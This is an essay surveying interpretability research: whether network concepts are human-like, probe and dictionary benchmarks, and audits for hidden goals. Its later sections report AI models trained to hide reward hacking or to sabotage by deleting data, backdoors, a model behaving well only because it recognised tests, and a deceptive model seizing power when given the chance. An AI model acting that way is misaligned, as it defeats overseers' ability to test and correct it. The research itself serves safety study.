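Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of evidence for a long problem. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from an Anthropic graph. Reading graphs for 10,000 tokens of reasoning, at an hour and a half each, would take about seven years of full-time work. AI agents could speed this up, and most tokens probably don't need a graph, but reliability is a harder problem. If an answer depends on five steps and each has an independent one-in-four chance of producing a satisfying graph, all five graphs will be satisfying only about once in 1,000 attempts. The real chances probably aren't independent, but even a much higher success rate would leave gaps in most long explanations.

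Researchers have identified intermediate steps in how large language models recall a capital, choose a rhyme and add two numbers, and have changed those steps with mostly predictable results. The strong form of the prediction that nobody can follow a network's computation is therefore wrong for some short tasks. For complex behaviour, it has so far held up. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts, and they expect to replace cross-layer transcoders with something better. To refute the prediction convincingly for complex behaviour, researchers would need to trace several dependent steps through a long piece of reasoning and correctly predict how changing an early one affects the rest.

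## Whether the concepts inside networks are human ones

A researcher who names a feature or traces how a network reached an answer has found a human description that fits, but the network's concepts could still differ from the ones people use, as Yudkowsky predicted in item 33 of his list. Some alien concepts are new to people but learnable, like the circular method of addition that small networks developed. Others might be impossible for people to understand, however well someone explained them.

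### Why different minds might share concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth developed, gives a reason to expect networks and humans to share concepts. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* divides it into two claims. The first is that only a little of the information about most systems matters to anything far away from them, and that human concepts summarise this information. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

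*Natural Latents*, an introduction to the idea, uses the example of a gas. Chaos quickly wipes out almost all information about the gas's earlier state except its average energy. Any human or AI that wants to predict the gas later on therefore has to track its energy, and gains nothing from remembering where each molecule was.

Wentworth and Lorell, in a paper also called *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but may use completely different internal variables. Suppose both observe many dogs, X₁ to Xₙ, and one agent has a variable Λ for the general properties of dogs. Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

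- Once you know Λ, the dogs tell you nothing more about one another, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- You can still work out Λ if you leave out any one dog.

If both conditions hold exactly, any other agent whose variables fully explain what the dogs have in common has enough information to calculate Λ. With that agent's variables held fixed, changing any single dog can't affect the other dogs or Λ, so those variables must determine Λ.

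The proof assumes that the agents divide the world into the same parts. It doesn't show that human concepts meet its conditions, or that a network would store Λ in a form anyone could read, so experiments are needed to find out whether real networks share human concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of this research, treats the hypothesis and the mathematics as separate claims and criticises the progress so far.

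### How similar networks are to one another

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that existing networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are shadows cast by the same world.

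Two networks may store the same information along different directions, so researchers compare which things each network treats as similar rather than comparing the networks number by number. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the 10 other captions that a language model represented most similarly. If three of those captions belong to pictures on the first list, the score for that picture is 0.3. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, about 0.01.

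Other measures use all the pairs of items at once. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between items in one network with the distances in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) mainly compares the few directions along which the items vary most.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on many tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely. But the similarity score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that was strong or weak.

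They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that, in an idealised world, some networks learn this measure of similarity:

similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and both appear in 3%, they occur together three times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1.10. If words and pictures both recorded every event completely, these rates would be the same in both, and networks would learn the same similarities from each. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to convey in a picture. Even so, the colour similarities that networks learned from text and from images were roughly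 alike, and both resembled human perception.

### Disputes over the evidence

A large model's width and depth can both raise the scores without any real agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that measures such as CKA rise with a network's width even for unrelated data. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, so the best score will be high partly by chance.

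Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and calculating the score again, many times. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeds:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14 after correction. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between language ability and CKA from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement.

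Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then questioned how much can be concluded from shared neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. With 15 million pictures, a vision model might choose a car in the same pose, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. As the collection grew to that size, agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection can't fully explain the drop.

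Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest 10 items. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On photographs with long captions, their agreement was 83–92% of the level between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA, which counts the full ordering of distances. More detailed captions raised agreement, but the gains stopped by 100 to 250 words.

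Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend for better language models to agree more with vision models did not hold for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed, human-written ones. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement. They again used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their result supports agreement on broad categories but doesn't answer the objection about details.

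*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes which models seem most aligned with vision. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is also no consensus on what the networks would be converging toward.

None of these scores directly compares a network with a person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. An internal state that usually occurs when a horse is present might mean "horse", or it might mean "horse, or cow seen at dusk". Even if two networks have matching states, we may not know which of these the states represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks develop similar structure but rejects the claim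 that they are converging on reality.

The results give the natural abstraction hypothesis modest support. Some of the vision models learned from unlabeled photographs, yet they grouped things in broadly the same way as models that learned from human language. But people chose what to photograph, so the two kinds of data aren't independent.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Different networks can also learn the same patterns, including ones that people don't perceive. An adversarial example is an image changed very slightly to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes exploit real patterns in the data. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

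"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image x. In a task with two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

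To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, the researchers did the following:

1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose a new label, such as "cat".
2. They changed the image almost invisibly until an ordinary classifier identified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the image "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal images with the correct labels.

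The training set looked mislabelled to a person. The researchers chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, for example relabelling every dog as a cat. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that learned from the visible content would do worse, because it would call normal dogs cats.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
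| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed, with new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The classifiers had learned something from the nearly invisible changes that also helped them classify ordinary images. Gabriel Goh later showed that a little visible information could have leaked into the version with random labels. The version with a fixed rule is more convincing, because the visible information there points to the wrong answer.

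Other networks learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs, and the ones that learned best from the changed images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. So the universality claim in *Zoom In*, that different networks form similar features, could be true of features that no person would notice.

These patterns may depend on the training task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. If so, the patterns are closer to shortcuts for classification than to a general, non-human way of representing the world. Ilyas and colleagues found that removing non-robust features from the training images produced a classifier that was harder to fool and still reasonably accurate.

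The experiment is the clearest evidence that networks can rely on features people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model relies on such features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That goes a little too far, because a person who can't see a faint pattern might still be able to measure it and describe it mathematically, as physicists do with ultraviolet light.

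### Chess learned without human games

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it can't have copied any concepts it shares with human players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes to detect human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to a full evaluation of the position.

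The probes recovered many concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from its raw board input, which shows that the network had computed something related to those concepts. Early in training, the total value of each side's pieces best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. King safety and mobility became important predictors much later. A second training run developed very similarly.

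McGrath and colleagues note that the probes usually recovered the human concepts incompletely, and that the probes show correlation without establishing that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose moves. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and former world chess champion, found differences between how AlphaZero's play developed and how human play did. Still, the results count against a strong form of the prediction that networks' concepts would be alien.

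*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) later reached a more pessimistic conclusion about another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The best probes identified strategic concepts with up to about 85% accuracy in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by the 15th of 18 layers. The researchers describe the later representations as "alien".

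A simpler explanation is that early layers are close to the board input, so a probe can detect an advanced pawn largely from where the pieces are, while later layers are used to choose a move and may discard information no longer needed for that. A low score in the later layers means the probe couldn't find the human concept, not that it found an alien one. When Lomasov and colleagues tested their best type of probe on games that start with shuffled pieces, its accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, which suggests that some of what it had detected was specific to familiar positions.

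### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse alternatives, and searched for directions that separated the two:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is an activation from the preferred line, z⁻ is one from the alternative, and v is the candidate concept. The search favoured directions with few non-zero entries. The researchers then tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples, and dropped the 97.6% that failed this test. They also dropped concepts that already appeared in human games.

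In the final test, four grandmasters solved puzzles built from the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved. If studying the solutions made no difference, and each player was as likely to get worse as better, all four would improve one time in 16. The percentages suggest that each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain may be a single extra correct answer. Practice with this kind of puzzle could also have raised the scores. The study is good evidence that a network can have concepts that experts lack and can partly learn, but weak evidence of how well they learn them.

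The test used another network as the student, and many of the directions that failed may not have been concepts at all, so the 97.6% failure rate doesn't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human understanding. The grandmasters' success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn either, because the concepts that passed were selected for being easy to teach.

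Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on both AlphaZero studies, hopes to use similar methods in other fields. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the players' comments suggested they understood some of the ideas, but that it was hard to tell how completely. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would want to explain a method to their colleagues as well as use it.

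According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks that tools, perhaps AI-based, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. That would work best for solutions that are hard because they have many familiar steps. If the steps used new concepts, someone would first have to learn those concepts, as the grandmasters did.

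### Human data and human labels

Language models' training on human text is one of two explanations for the human-like findings that don't assume intelligent systems naturally arrive at human concepts. It cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaZero and Othello-GPT developed human concepts without human text or examples. Othello-GPT worked out the state of the board from random legal moves.

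These are limited counterexamples, because people invented the games. The importance of king safety follows from the rules of chess, so any strong player might discover it. No comparable rules would lead a system to discover sarcasm or embarrassment. The directions for emotions and character traits in language models probably do depend on human text, but researchers have no equivalent of AlphaZero to test this. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make systems converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

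The second explanation is that researchers label what they recognise. A probe for king safety can detect only king safety. People who examine a neuron's strongest activations choose the nearest concept they know, and a language model that writes the labels has learned its concepts from people too. Suppose a network's category matches "dog" in 95 of every 100 photographs but includes some wolves and leaves out some puppies. Almost anyone would label it "dog", and the difference would appear only in unusual cases.

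This bias affects the results. Heap and colleagues showed that labels can score well even on random networks, which have learned nothing. But the bias can't easily explain successful predictions about new cases. When swapping "France" for "China" inside a model changes its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, the label has captured something the model uses. Where such tests fall short, the network's concept may differ from the human label, which could explain some of what Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons missed.

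Schut and colleagues reduced the labelling problem by searching for concepts without naming them first and removing those already found in human games. However, they kept only concepts that another network could learn. Successful teaching can prove that humans can learn some new concepts, but not that they can learn all of them.

### Reinforcement learning and superhuman systems

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results instead of training it to imitate examples. If human text is the main reason that language models seem familiar, their concepts may become less human as developers rely more on rewards. The change could be gradual, because this training usually starts with a model that has already learned from text and can reuse its concepts. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples and still developed many human chess concepts, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily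 lead to alien ones. A more direct test would measure whether the same labels predict a language model's behaviour less well after reinforcement learning than before.

Labelling bias would instead lead researchers to overestimate how well they understand every network, probably most for systems beyond human skill, whose new concepts nobody would recognise. A monitor based on human labels could show plausible, familiar concepts and miss the one that determined the decision. Searching for unnamed concepts would help, but Schut and colleagues did this in chess, where they could rely on AlphaZero being stronger than any person. In a field where nobody can check the answers, researchers might not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar concept is an insight or a mistake.

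By 2024, Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts about what to do to differ from ours more than its concepts about the physical world. AlphaZero gives mixed evidence on this. It shares some concepts with people that help a player decide what to do, such as king safety and mobility, but the concepts that were new to grandmasters also concerned which moves to choose. Olah had predicted that systems beyond human level would use crisp but alien concepts, and the puzzle results suggest that people can learn at least some of these. But grandmasters have spent most of their lives on chess, and the people overseeing a future system may have no comparable expertise in what it does.

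## Whether the understanding works when it is used

A label can fit a network's ordinary behaviour and still miss what matters in an unusual case. Researchers can test whether they understand a model well enough by using that understanding for a practical job, such as catching harmful requests, and comparing the results with those of a simpler method. An explanation that captures something real should often help. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because even an accurate explanation may be no use for a particular job.

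### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran this kind of test on feature dictionaries and published negative results in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous request contained.

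The researchers trained detectors on Gemma 2 9B's activations for about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were not in the training data. They expected detectors that used dictionary features to do best on these prompts, because a detector with only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

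Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better on the new prompts, with a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A detector that used a single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

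Part of the problem was that the dictionary left out some of the information in the activations. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. The drop was roughly 20 times as large on new prompts, so testing only on familiar ones would have made the loss look negligible.

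Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for dictionaries repeatedly misled them at first, but the advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against.

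Dictionaries did poorly here, but the results are still fairly good for legibility. A probe using a single direction in Gemma's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the harmful ones were disguised in ways not included in its training data. But the probe needed thousands of labelled examples, and it doesn't show how the model recognises harm. It also detects the user's intentions, whereas the fourth prediction is about the model's own.

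Probes can also detect some misconduct by the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games the measure of its success instead of doing the task, and probes that can detect this signal as the model runs.

### Making a model do something

*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on hundreds of concepts. In the steering test, the researchers gave a model a request, such as where to go today, and a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model scored whether the reply was fluent, answered the request and included the concept. Telling the model to include the concept and training it on examples both worked better than turning up the dictionary feature that best predicted the concept.

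Peng and colleagues point out that prompting is a strong competitor here, since developers train models to follow instructions and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy one. Prompting would help less with a model that was hiding something, because nobody could rely on it to obey an instruction to be honest.

Another reason dictionaries did badly was how the researchers chose the features. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label features in *Steering LLMs?*, steering came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning method, so the dictionaries did contain useful directions. But someone with labelled examples could use them to train a probe or fine-tune the model instead, so this result gives them little reason to build a dictionary. More encouragingly, features chosen without labelled examples still had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels.

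A direction that detects a behaviour well may be useless for controlling it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and Anthropic had shown that simple probes can catch models that have one. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the same questions Anthropic had used and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor won't know the trigger. The failure of the first direction fits Park and colleagues' theory, in which the direction that measures a concept generally differs from the one that changes it.

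### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues defend dictionaries as better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified. These failures do not undermine that defence, because in each case the researchers had named the concept first. A concept nobody specified in advance may still be familiar once someone points it out, so finding one is not evidence that dictionaries reveal concepts new to people.

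Smith and colleagues found an example in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They checked and found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a detector could have scored well by spotting questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before running the comparison. The corrections probably helped the linear probe as well, so the published scores understate what the dictionary contributed.

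Even this advantage is not exclusive, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary linear probe.

OpenAI has used dictionaries to look for the cause of an unexpected behaviour that one model has and a closely related one lacks. The method picks out the features whose activity differs most between the two models, then steers the model with each of them while a judge model checks whether the behaviour appears. Testing every feature this way would take too much computation. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can therefore miss the most important cause, because the features that changed most may not be the ones responsible.

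### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The fourth prediction was that people would not be able to read the goals or deceptions that make a system dangerous. Anthropic tested a mild version of this in 2025 with an auditing game like the one Olah's team had proposed for image networks. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models have systematic biases, so they give high scores to some answers that people don't want. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic trained a model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so, and that four teams then investigated it.

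The investigators did not know the model's objective. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which is generally sceptical about dictionaries, lists extracting this hidden goal as one of the things dictionaries have been useful for. This is evidence against the prediction, because the model had been trained to hide the goal.

The auditing game is still far from the case that worries Yudkowsky, because the researchers trained the objective into the model themselves and the auditors know there may be something to find. Training on one narrow behaviour can also leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make the model easier to audit than one whose goals emerged from ordinary training. A success with a dictionary doesn't show that the dictionary was necessary, since a team might have found the same goal by questioning the model or searching its training data.

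Anthropic later ran a blind game with three models it had trained to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The models generally misbehaved only during internal use at Anthropic, which is a realistic difficulty. But Anthropic did not train them to make the sabotage hard to detect or to evade the audit, so the game was easier than the first in that respect.

### Using neurons as tools

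If neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, they should be useful without a dictionary or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models in the second of their November 2026 studies. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words they contribute to the output. The researchers then used these neurons for three kinds of task.

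- **Detecting harmful text.** The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
- **Steering.** Adding the directions that the neurons write changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.
- **Auditing.** The researchers compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, general misbehaviour that a model had picked up from narrow training, and traits it had absorbed from apparently unrelated data.

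As in DeepMind's results, methods that used labelled examples were usually better at detection. The steering result is more impressive, because steering with the neurons worked as well as methods that had been trained. The auditing method works only when the auditor also has the original model. It has a good chance of success if, as Shone and Dunlap found, fine-tuning mostly reuses functions the neurons already had, because the auditor can then recognise them.

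Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Developers usually judge this by whether the model does worse on questions about the subject. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors, and the neurons helped show how. Studying internals can add to the usual test because a model that has learned not to give a fact can score as badly as one that has forgotten it, but someone might still be able to recover the hidden knowledge.

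### Models that describe activations in words

Instead of labelling features one by one, researchers can train a model to describe a whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation h into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

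h → description → h′

Reinforcement learning rewards the two copies for making h′ close to h. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't restore it.

But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The two copies could develop a private code in which a phrase about the weather stands for something else. The first copy could invent details that the second has learned to ignore. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, warns that the method may hallucinate the thinking that people are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which part of the description.

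Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on questions where they knew the right answer, such as the occupation of a user who had hinted at it, and found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When a finding had no known answer, they tried to confirm it with other interpretability methods and by changing the prompt. They also had AI agents work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents given the descriptions outperformed those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This test is the most convincing, because descriptions that were in a private code, or were made up but plausible, would not have helped the agents find the right answer.

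Anthropic used these descriptions before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions showed that in some cases the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its text, so reading the transcript alone would not have revealed it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the problem had already affected an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

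This is among the best evidence that reading internals can matter for safety, because it concerned a leading model before release and a behavioural test had given a misleading result. The 8% does not measure how the model would behave in the real world, though. The steering only partly suppressed the awareness, and Nanda's team warns that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in this kind of experiment. Steering could make a model behave badly just by disrupting it.

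The case also answers some of the doubts that Potts (2025) raised that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He is optimistic about the field but felt he had no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without, as far as the public knows, using its circuits or activations. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. Sonnet 4.5 suggests that they are starting to fail.

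### How much understanding is enough

Lindsey's team had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of research on them. Nanda's team cites this to support its shift from full reverse-engineering to practical problems.

They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately dictionaries reconstruct activations for a given number of active features. In hindsight they think this taught them little, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would allow researchers to do. They now recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and building something more elaborate only if those fail. They also acknowledge that a practical test can mislead. For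 example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test but miss every model that lies more carefully.

Introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin summarised the new aim as picking up perhaps 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would catch any one concept 81% of the time. Suppose a deceptive plan involves five concepts, and the chances of catching them are independent. A monitor that needs to catch only one of the five to detect the plan would miss it about once in 4,000 times, while a monitor that needs all five would miss it 65% of the time. In practice the chances won't be independent, because dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and a deceptive plan may consist largely of those.

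In 2025, Amodei proposed a more ambitious aim, an "MRI for AI" that would reliably find a wide range of problems even in very advanced models. Partial understanding can show that a problem exists, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, but showing that no serious problem remains requires far more evidence, because it has to cover the parts of the model nobody has explained.

Others object that practical tests reward the wrong research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability requires the effort of studying internals but gets compared with methods that don't, so research survives by winning the comparison rather than by producing understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from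 modest improvements.

The results so far favour the view of Nanda's team on which methods to use now. Probes and simple steering have produced many of the practical successes, and dictionaries have mostly helped people find things to investigate. But these results are weak evidence about whether fuller understanding would be useful, since nobody has yet understood a large model that well. Nanda and his co-authors themselves describe ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't think it should stop.

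### Inputs unlike the test data

In November 2026, testingthewaters warned that explanations may fail on unfamiliar text, and that warning applies to all these tools. It matters because people keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities in models years after training, which is partly why Elhage and colleagues did their research in 2021. To test labels on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt, researchers could invent a small world with random rules, show the model a series of observations from it and ask for the next one. They could then check whether their labels still helped to predict the model's answer.

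DeepMind's experiment measured a small version of this problem. The lost information hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered much more on new jailbreaks. The linear probe lost almost nothing, so such failures aren't inevitable. But the new jailbreaks were fairly similar to the old ones. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, where whole conversations drew a model into a role, a probe for truth began to rank false answers above true ones.

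Some dangerous behaviour might leave no sign in a model's activations during ordinary use. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for using one, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model could still seize power when an opportunity came. Researchers would have to simulate such opportunities and read the model's activations there, but the model might recognise the simulation as a test.
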